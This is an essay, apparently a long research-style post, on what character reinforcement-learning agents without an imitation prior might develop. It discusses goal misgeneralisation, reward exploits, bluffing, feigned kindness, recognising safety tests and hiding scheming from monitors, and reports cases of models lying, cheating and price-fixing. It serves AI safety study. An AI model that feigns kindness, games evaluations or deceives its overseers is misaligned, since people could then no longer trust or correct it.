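In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. An agent trained from scratch is like the model before this training, because no prompt means anything to it. Its designers could add an input that marks episodes in which cheating is allowed, but the agent would have to learn what the mark means by training with and without it, under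 different rewards.

A from-scratch agent has no imitated villains, but it also lacks the imitated characters through which good conduct might spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an experiment at OpenAI with two models trained identically for 95% of the compute. For the rest, one model received standard data and the other was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution in health conversations. The second model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. The team connects this result to persona selection. A from-scratch agent rewarded for honesty in one task would have no honest characters to draw on in the next.

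### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent with no villains to imitate can still do harm, even when nothing is wrong with its reward.

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

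They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level. As long as the coin is always at the end,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R']\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

so no amount of training on those levels can favour one goal over the other. As with equally good chess moves, something else has to break the tie. Here it was probably that "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin".

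The error can be hard to see in a score. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect them without aiming for them. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found it hard to say exactly what the agent was pursuing. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where the critic's estimate was highest.

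"Runs to the right" still fairly describes the agent as well as its moves. The habit held across levels and training runs with different seeds, so it passes the tests of consistency and prediction. Nobody would call the agent deceptive or aggressive, but a more powerful agent with the same kind of mistake could do great harm, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Exploits in hide-and-seek

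Reward can also lead an agent to achieve the intended goal in a way its designers never considered. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

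Each team's progress created a new problem for the other. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the area, away from the shelter.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground, so an agent on a box could hold it and move with it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. Some agents also exploited errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders left the play area, using boxes as shields.

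Each case arose because the programmed world differed from the one the designers had in mind, and competition rewarded the agents for exploiting the difference. A human player who rode a box might be cheating, because people know that games have unstated rules. Nothing in the agents' reward or environment prohibited it. "Cheating" therefore describes how the move looks to someone who knows what the designers intended, not a trait that would predict, for instance, whether the same agent would mislead its teammates.

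### Bluffing without a liar

Deception seems a harder case because it involves giving someone else a false belief. DeepNash, a DeepMind agent, learned to bluff at the board game Stratego without human examples. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. When one piece attacks another, both players see the two ranks, and the stronger piece usually wins. The Spy is very weak but can capture the strongest piece, the 10, by attacking it.

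*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game against a person in which DeepNash chased an 8 with a hidden Scout, a piece of rank 2. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the 10 and lost the Spy trying to capture it. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 attacking it.

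DeepNash was trained to reach an equilibrium, and a smaller game shows why this leads to bluffing. Suppose a player's hidden piece is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong piece always advances, and a weak one can advance or stay for 0 points. If the piece advances and the opponent retreats, the player gains 1. If the opponent attacks instead, the player gains 2 with a strong piece and loses 2 with a weak one.

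| How often the weak piece advances | Opponent's best reply | Player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Retreat | 0.50 |
| One time in three | Attack and retreat are equally good | 0.67 |
| Always | Attack | 0 |

A player who never bluffs loses points because the opponent can safely retreat from every advance. The best rate of bluffing, $q$, is the one that leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. For an advancing piece, attack and retreat must give the same average result:

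$$\frac{2-2q}{1+q}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Hidden information and opposed interests are enough to make bluffing advantageous, even for an agent with no taste for lying. The same policy also advances its strong pieces, which is an honest signal. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience, because a human observer would naturally interpret the behaviour that way. DeepNash did not build an explicit model of its opponent's beliefs, although its network might have learned to represent something similar.

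The move was deceptive, since it worked by misleading someone. To show that DeepNash itself is deceptive, researchers would have to test whether it misleads a partner in a game where doing so brings no advantage. People who bluff at poker are not usually thought dishonest elsewhere, and there is even less reason to expect DeepNash to deceive in other settings.

### Aggression and scarce apples

In a 2017 experiment by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, two agents collected apples in a small simulated world. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no reward in itself, but agents trained where apples were scarce learned to fire more often than those trained where apples were plentiful.

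An agent can get more apples by attacking a rival when apples are scarce. Suppose that aiming takes 5 steps and a hit removes the rival for 25 steps. If there are enough apples for each agent to eat one at every step, the attacker misses 5 apples while aiming and gains nothing from the rival's absence. If one apple appears every 5 steps and the agents share them equally, the attacker loses only half an apple while aiming. It then gets 5 apples during the rival's absence instead of 2.5, for a net gain of 2 apples.

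The agent attacks because apples are scarce and its reward counts only its own apples. Whether "aggressive" describes the agent itself depends on what it does when conditions change. An agent that learned to attack during a shortage might keep attacking after the shortage ended, and calling it "aggressive" would then help predict conduct that the situation no longer explained. If the attacks stopped as soon as apples became plentiful, "aggressive" would describe only how the agent acts when food is short.

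### MACHIAVELLI's text games

These agents had very few ways to do harm. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2023), offers many more. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses among actions, with labels for conduct such as killing, stealing and deception. Pan and colleagues tested reward-trained agents and language models on the same games. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained on reward without ethical constraints achieved the most and behaved worst, but GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between ethics and success.

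Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten games, using the smaller language model LLaMA 2 7B instead of GPT-4. The harm scores below are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100, and lower is better.

| Agent | Game points | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
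| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained on reward with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model with a moral prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

The reward-trained agent committed 62% more violations than the random agent. The language model committed no more violations than the random agent, but it also scored hardly any more points, so its record is weak evidence about its ethics. It played each game without practice, whereas the reward-trained agent had trained on that game.

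Adding a moral statement to the prompt had little effect on this small language model, cutting its violations by about 6%. Killing fell from 81 to 77 and non-physical harm from 101 to 89, but deception stayed at about 108 and spying rose from 105 to 112.

The penalty for harm was much more effective. It removed about nine-tenths of the reward-trained agent's extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only 7%. Little of the extra harm was therefore necessary for a high score. The unpenalised agent did it because its reward included no penalty for harm, so it would take a harmful route even for a small gain in points.

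The choice of games makes reward-trained agents look worse than they might elsewhere. Pan and colleagues selected their 30 test games because points and harm were correlated in them. Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of those 30, favouring games with the most kinds of unethical conduct. The score also totals violations over a whole playthrough, so an agent that gets further in a story may have more chances to commit them.

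More importantly, the reward-trained agent depended on human text. Mujtaba and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues before them, used DeBERTa, a language model pretrained on human text, to turn each possible action into numbers. The agent learned from reward which actions to choose, but it began with a representation of what the words meant. Human authors had also written every option, including the villainous ones. The benchmark therefore shows that reward can favour bad conduct when an agent has bad options to choose from, but not what conduct an agent would invent without human text.

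The penalty for harm depended on human knowledge too. A second use of DeBERTa supplied the ratings of immorality, harm and power-seeking on which the penalty was based. Mujtaba and colleagues propose a different control for use after training, which mixes the agent's choices with those of classifiers trained on human labels:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)P_{\text{RL}}(a)+\alpha P_{\text{label}}(a)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the score for killing dropped from 162 to 101. Points also fell, to an average of about 16 across the kinds of conduct the team tried to reduce. A separate setting of 0 or 1 determines whether the classifier discourages or encourages the labelled conduct, so one wrong digit could encourage the conduct it was meant to discourage, just as a wrong sign on a driver's collision weight would reward collisions.

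### Whether one bad habit would spread

Emergent misalignment is alarming because training a model on one fault changes its unrelated conduct. Harmful behavior can also spread in an agent trained without human data, but it spreads to situations the agent has learned to treat as similar, and those similarities need not be similarities of character.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It had generalised by colour, so when the researchers offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted.

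In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce and chests plentiful in training. When the researchers reversed this, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying. Its habit of collecting keys had spread to something that looked like a key. This differs from human greed, since a greedy person would not try to pick up a picture of a key.

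Baker and colleagues measured how well their hide-and-seek agents' skills carried over to five new tasks. After further training on each task, the agents did modestly better on three of them than agents that had not played hide-and-seek. The researchers think the agents reused some of what they had learned to perceive, but that their skills were too entangled to reuse easily. The tests measured ability rather than harmful conduct, but they gave no sign that behaviour learned in one game readily becomes a general tendency.

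For a direct test, researchers could take a trained driving policy like the one by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues and reward it for running red lights on one set of streets. They would then check whether, on other streets, it also cut in more often, left less room for cyclists or stopped giving way to pedestrians. They would need to give a second copy the same amount of extra training with a harmless reward, to separate the effect of rewarding red-light running from the effect of any further training. Several training runs would show whether the side effects followed a pattern.

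If learning to run red lights made the car drive faster everywhere, that would be ordinary spread through a shared habit. It would be closer to emergent misalignment if the car also began blocking other vehicles when it gained nothing by doing so. Even a language model's conduct is unlikely to be perfectly unified. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of good conduct and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11.

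### Which kind of harm is easier to foresee

If personas explain most of what an assistant does, Marks and colleagues expect its dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. People know these traits from life and from stories, so they know what to test for. Some of the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues studied wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

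The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. That model passed the same questions, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues caution that the search was easier because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for.

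The CoinRun agent offered nothing comparable. On its training levels, running to the coin and running to the end of the level are the same behaviour, so watching it there for longer would not have shown which one it had learned. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let an agent in this game ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its results, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state requested it only after the agent had made a mistake. That internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, in which case it could not have indicated that the coin was in an unusual place.

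People can still foresee such failures by studying the training environment. Designers can list the things that always accompany the reward and vary them one at a time. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. But designers have to think of moving the coin first, and in a richer world many things may accompany the reward unnoticed.

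## What general agents without an imitation prior might be like

The agents trained from scratch so far play games, drive simulated cars or control simulated bodies. A general agent could learn almost any task, perhaps including running a company or doing scientific research. Nobody has built such an agent, so predictions about how it would behave are based on arguments about how it would have to work and on hints from the existing agents.

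### Imitation or search

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) makes the most pessimistic prediction. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever it gains by doing so, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it.

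His argument starts from the example of a system that can found a company and run it for years. This takes a long series of good decisions, which random choices would almost never produce, and he thinks only two explanations of how the system finds them work in practice. One is imitation, in which the system does what a skilled person would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will bring about the future it prefers.

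Byrnes holds that this kind of search is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever achieves the objective. An innocent objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make that outcome as probable as possible, which might mean drugging the human. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a lie but loses 10 if someone detects it. The agent tells the truth if people detect half of all lies, because its expected loss is 5 points, but lies if they detect one in 20, because the expected loss is then only 0.5. Imitators avoid this by default because most of the people they imitate are not ruthless.

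The last step in his argument is that superintelligence needs search. People invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, and he thinks a system that could do the same would have to go far beyond its human data. Either language models remain imitators and some other kind of AI overtakes them, or developers find a way to make language models really search. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to ruthlessness.

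This argument applies most directly to a general agent trained from scratch, because it has no imitation to restrain it. Ineffable Intelligence plans to build something close to such an agent, which Sequoia describes as a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to new branches of mathematics through its own experience. Silver's backers and Byrnes therefore agree about what search could achieve, but disagree about what the resulting agent would be like to live with.

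The claim that there are only two explanations is less well supported than the rest. When a commenter asked for the argument behind it, Byrnes replied that if another plausible route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the state of research, but it doesn't rule out mixtures of imitation and search, which may matter more than either alone.

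"Ruthless" also describes an ideal searcher better than the trained agents that researchers have examined. The CoinRun agent ran past its coin, and other agents hoarded keys they could not use. This behaviour is less single-minded than ruthlessness, though no kinder. One commenter argued that a planning agent maximises its own internal estimate of value, which could attach to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter conceded that a long enough search might find plans that score highly on the agent's idea of loyalty without being loyal.

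### Why people are an exception

People also search for ways to get what they want, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and attributes it to social instincts, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. He gives the example of a woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter, even though nobody would ever know how they behaved.

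His earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* explains why just learning about people would not have this effect. Someone without social drives who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that he wants it and that queuing is a way to get it, but has no reason to queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people would also feel some desire to fit in with Ahmed, or to avoid looking like him. Understanding another mind does not produce that desire, since hunters can work out what their prey wants without wanting to fit in with it. Similarly, an agent that learns to represent its partner's character in order to earn reward need not care about the partner.

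If social instincts are part of a reward function, designers could in principle write something similar for an agent. Byrnes is working on this and thinks a solution probably exists. He isn't certain, because human kindness might depend on having a human body and growing up at human speed in a human community, which developers could hardly provide for an AI.

Another commenter thought the right selection pressure might be enough. Evolution favoured people who seemed to be good allies, and mostly produced people who are. Someone who pretended to care about their friends while exploiting them would probably be found out and lose friends. Developers could apply similar pressure to AI, with other AIs as judges, and can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch each other.

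Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works. If kindness serves its goals, the agent will notice and act kindly for as long as that remains true, so selecting for kind behavior at best favors real and feigned kindness equally. He adds that evolution selected the reward function itself, whereas AI developers normally write the reward function and train the agent on it.

The copying argument assumes that the agent can tell when kindness benefits it and can keep up a pretence with little effort. The commenter doubts this. Byrnes thinks pretence tires people because they find it unpleasant, and that keeping two stories apart is otherwise easy, as when people discuss a television plot and then the actors. The commenter may be right about an agent of modest ability, because always being kind could be easier to learn than being kind only when it benefits the agent. That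 advantage should shrink as the agent gets better at telling when kindness benefits it.

### Whether AlphaZero's games taught it to be unkind

AlphaZero shows no sign of kindness, but critics of the pessimistic view point out that it would never have learned any from zero-sum games. An agent trained in environments where players can gain together might learn to take others' interests into account.

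Agents do learn to cooperate where the reward is shared, as the Overcooked experiments showed. What matters for character is whether the cooperation would outlast its reward. Suppose two agents meet again and again. Each earns 3 points per meeting if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that exploits a cooperative partner earns 5. The partner cooperates until someone exploits it, and never again afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's two options are worth

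$$\text{cooperate: }\frac{3}{1-0.9}=30,\qquad \text{exploit: }5+\frac{0.9\times 1}{1-0.9}=14$$

so it cooperates. Now suppose that the partner is too weak or too trusting to retaliate and goes on cooperating whatever happens. Exploiting it is then worth $5/(1-0.9)=50$, and cooperating is still worth 30. The same agent, with the same reward, is a loyal partner to its equals and exploits the helpless.

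AlphaZero was trained on zero-sum games, which is a good reason not to treat it as evidence that agents trained from scratch must be unkind. But this doesn't show that such agents would be kind in a world with shared gains, since an agent can look after another for mutual benefit without being kind, as brewers do with yeast.

Cooperation might still persist as a habit. *Foom & Doom 2* rejects the idea that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. Evidence from small agents suggests that this depends on what happened in training. The CoinRun agent's habit of running right largely disappeared once the coin was elsewhere in a few training levels. By analogy, an agent that benefited from betrayal in 5% of its training encounters would probably learn when to betray, but one that never had the opportunity to betray might keep cooperating,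 at least until it worked out that betrayal was an option.

Other agents might also protect the weak by refusing to deal with anyone who exploits them. Byrnes expects a clever ruthless agent to behave well around such agents for as long as it has to. He allows that the outcome could change if AIs could read one another's minds, since the agent could then no longer hide its motives by behaving well.

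Kahn reports that Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team at Ineffable, previously studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate or compete. At DeepMind he worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the video game Quake III Arena. The company therefore has someone who knows how to build environments where agents can gain together. Capture the flag would teach only limited generosity, because players help their own side to beat the other.

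### What a simulation can establish

Silver has said that simulations will show how such agents behave toward others, including lesser intelligences. Weaker partners are the right ones to watch because they cannot deter exploitation. If an agent exploits them in simulation, developers learn this before it can harm anyone.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If an agent causes no harm in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm in trials of that kind is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 harmless trials, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 harms a day for an agent that makes a million similar decisions daily.

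The estimate also covers only situations like the ones in the trials. An agent that treats weaker agents well and an agent that does so only while they are useful will behave the same way in every simulation where the weaker agents are useful. Developers can tell the two apart by making some of the weaker agents useless, just as moving the coin separated two goals in CoinRun. They would also have to vary whether the partner can retaliate, whether anyone seems to be watching, and anything else that might explain the good behaviour.

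A more capable agent might recognise that it is being tested. Byrnes is sceptical of staged experiments for this reason and notes that language models already show some awareness of when people are evaluating them. A from-scratch agent trained only in simulation would be easier to test in one respect, since it would never have read about safety tests and might not know that an outside world existed. But people eventually want such an agent to work in the outside world, where it would learn that this world exists. If it also keeps learning for months or years, as Silver and Sutton propose, it will have changed somewhat since it passed the test.

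Developers can also weaken a test by using it too often to adjust the training. Suppose that one trained agent in ten cares about weaker agents and always passes, while the other nine pass only 10% of the time. The probability that an agent cares, given that it passed, is then $0.10/(0.10+0.09)$, or about 53%. If developers keep adjusting the training until the uncaring agents pass half the time, that probability falls to about 18%. Byrnes fears something similar for tests that look inside the network. Developers who found scheming could train again and probably get the same result, or train the agent not to show the warning sign and risk teaching it to hide its thoughts.

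### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. People would still influence what those agents pursue. Byrnes quotes Silver and Sutton's plan for this in a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. For example, if a user asked for help learning Spanish, the reward could be the user's exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use this feedback to adjust the reward.

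Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. If $\phi$ stands for measurable results such as exam scores, $w$ for the weights on them and $U$ for the user's feedback, a simple version is

$$\max_w\;U(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \phi_t\cdot w\Big]$$

The agent learns to earn reward under the current weights, and the user's feedback then changes the weights. If the agent raised exam scores by drilling the user on past papers, a user who still couldn't order lunch in Madrid would complain, and the weight on exams would fall. Conditioned driving policies use weights in a similar way, but their designers had to choose the numbers. Here the user only has to say whether the result is good, so a small amount of human data could guide a lot of learning.

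The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the rest of their case for safety. Agents that interact continuously with the world could learn to notice unintended consequences and adjust. Progress would also face natural limits, because real-world work such as medical studies takes time.

On Byrnes's account of search, user satisfaction is one more thing to maximise, so an agent can raise $U$ either by teaching well or by persuading the user that they have learned a lot. Using both the exam and the feedback is better than using either alone, because the exam guards against flattery and the feedback guards against teaching to the test. But this protection lasts only as long as the agent cannot influence both measures, and a very capable agent might find ways to influence almost anything that people measure.

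In discussing evolution, Byrnes argues that AI developers lack an outer process that selects reward functions. Silver and Sutton's two levels partly answer this by proposing one. But that process would select reward functions whose agents leave people satisfied, so it would have the same difficulty distinguishing real kindness from a good imitation.

A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton wondered whether such an agent would ever become dangerous. An agent that exploits loopholes in its reward may never become very capable, in which case developers would have to solve much of the problem of specifying rewards just to make it work. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess determine who has won. Byrnes expects developers to fix obvious faults. He thought the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, came from a minor problem in its training that companies would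 soon correct.

The objection holds for faults that hurt performance, because developers notice those. An agent that pauses a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing will not become a great Tetris player. But misleading a customer who remains satisfied does not lower the agent's score on any measure its developers watch, so wanting a more capable agent gives them no reason to find and correct this fault.

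### How far imitation can go

If search is the source of the danger, imitation should be comparatively safe. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument is roughly that a good imitator does what the people it learned from would do in its place, and hardly anyone would try to wipe out humanity.

The argument applies only to systems that imitate, not to a model that has since had extensive training on reward or to an agent that never imitated anyone. Even for imitators, learning to predict people is a weak safeguard against very rare acts. If people would do something once in a billion opportunities and a model gives it a probability of one in a million, the model's predictions are hardly any worse on average, but it will do the thing a thousand times as often as people would. Text also contains more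 than ordinary human conduct, and a model can imitate the villains in it.

Some of Byrnes's commenters thought imitation could go further than he allows. People invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If a model could imitate the way people learn, it might go far beyond its training data and keep the social instincts that came with the imitation. With such an agent, there would be no need to take the risks of training from scratch.

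Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate a person, Joe, before or after he spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He says it cannot imitate Joe's learning in a way that carries over to new subjects. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 category theory students would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but he does not think it would learn how to invent a new field. He compares imitating human learning to imitating the way AlphaZero improves through self-play.

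He also proposes sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years to see whether they build new sciences, as humanity did. To keep making progress, the models would have to update their weights with their own discoveries, which would require some way of choosing which discoveries to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, success would act as a training objective, and its influence would gradually replace that of the human text.

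One commenter suggested continuing to train the model's character throughout, and thought it more likely than not that this would keep such AIs nice. A toy model shows what the two disagree about. Let $s$ be the share of a model's conduct that comes from its original character, and suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of what shaped it before. If a fraction $c$ of the new material is character training,

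$$s_{t+1}=0.95\,s_t+0.05\,c$$

With $c=0$, the share falls to about 8% after 50 rounds and below 1% after 100. With $c=0.2$, it never falls below 20%. Real networks do not mix their influences in such simple proportions, but character training can stop the share from reaching zero. Nobody knows whether 20% is enough when the other 80% comes from rewarding results. The commenter thinks it might be, because people interpret new experiences in light of values they already have.

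### Heavy reinforcement learning on a language model

Language models with a lot of reinforcement learning already get their ability from both imitation and reinforcement learning, though in unknown proportions. *Foom & Doom 2* gives an invented example in which a model has one chance in $10^{50}$ of solving a hard mathematical problem before any training. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in the chance of success, or 95%.

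Byrnes concludes that today's models owe nearly all their ability to imitation, which helps explain why they are mostly nice. But a model's character could change with far fewer doublings than its ability requires. In the earlier example of careful, reckless and malicious characters, the strongest reward raised the malicious one from 5% to 91%, which is only a little over four doublings. So a model could keep nearly everything it learned from people and still end up with a different character, also learned from them.

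The evidence about what reward training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. This suggests that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models on difficult chess puzzles, the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

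Another reason Marks and colleagues expect personas to last is that networks tend to reuse what they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. Most post-training consists of conversations that a knowledgeable person could hold, so adapting an existing persona is an easy way to do well. They think this might change if developers trained models on tasks with no human counterpart, such as reading industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

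*Foom & Doom 2* is more pessimistic about ordinary training. Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that lasts only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Training on human preferences reduces the third kind but cannot distinguish the first two, which look the same. Rewarding success by any means then favours betrayal. The proportions he gives for the three kinds are illustrative, with some support from users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

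The finding that personas remained as useful in 2025 as before is also weak evidence, because Marks and colleagues describe it as an intuition and report no measurement. In one relevant observation, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking it as part of a conversation, and the model continued it as if it came from a computer file. So a heavily trained model can still behave much like one that has only been pretrained when it is outside its usual role.

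In another test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation. The user was about to toss a coin to decide whether the Assistant would work out a probability for a pair of dice or help to poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the model from before post-training typically wrote the two results about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had affected text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could be a sign of agency outside the persona, or post-training may have spread the persona's preferences more widely than intended. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the matter.

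Bad conduct also doesn't show whether a model is searching for whatever works or playing a character. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A searcher would do this because it raises profits, but a model playing a hard-nosed businessman would do the same because such men behave that way in stories.

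DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a rare case of a model that went straight from pretraining to large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that the model mixed languages in its written reasoning, which was often hard to read. Rewarding final answers had evidently weakened some human writing habits, but this change in style is weak evidence of whether the model became more or less honest. Reward can also strengthen good traits. OpenAI found that training on honesty and caution in health conversations improved conduct elsewhere. The choice of which behavior to reward may therefore matter as much as the amount of reward.

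A direct test would start with one pretrained model and train copies of it for increasing lengths of time, using only problems with checkable answers. Researchers would measure whether persona vectors still changed each copy's behavior, and whether traits that go together in people still went together in the copy. If personas erode, adding the vector for one trait should gradually stop producing the related traits. If the model merely shifts from one persona to another, its traits should change but still go together as they do in people.

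### Predictions about a general from-scratch agent

The small agents suggest a third possibility besides ruthlessness and kindness, which is a collection of habits with no general character behind them. The three possibilities imply different conduct:

| Situation | Ruthless search | Learned concern for others | Collection of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker agent cannot retaliate | Exploits it if this pays | Accepts some loss to avoid harming it | Does whatever worked with similar-looking agents |
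| A user would be satisfied with a false answer | Gives it if detection is unlikely | Tells the truth | Depends on which kinds of answer earned reward |
| The agent enters a new kind of world | Finds new means to the same end | Shows the same concern in new ways | Repeats old habits, some of them pointless |
| The agent becomes more capable | Hides its misconduct better | Gets better at helping | Gets better at some tasks, with unpredictable side effects |

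Byrnes expects ruthless search from such agents. Silver and Sutton hope that experience and feedback will produce something closer to concern for others, or at least conduct that people can keep correcting. Marks and colleagues call such agency shoggoth-like, which implies only that knowing about human characters would do little to help predict the agent.

When asked what would count against his view, Byrnes said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from random weights, and got a result that was not psychopathic. He added that confusion is weaker than changing his mind. Telling evidence would be an agent that gave something up for a partner who could neither repay nor punish it, even though its training had never rewarded doing so. Politeness would not be enough, because he expects a ruthless agent to be polite when it benefits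 from it.
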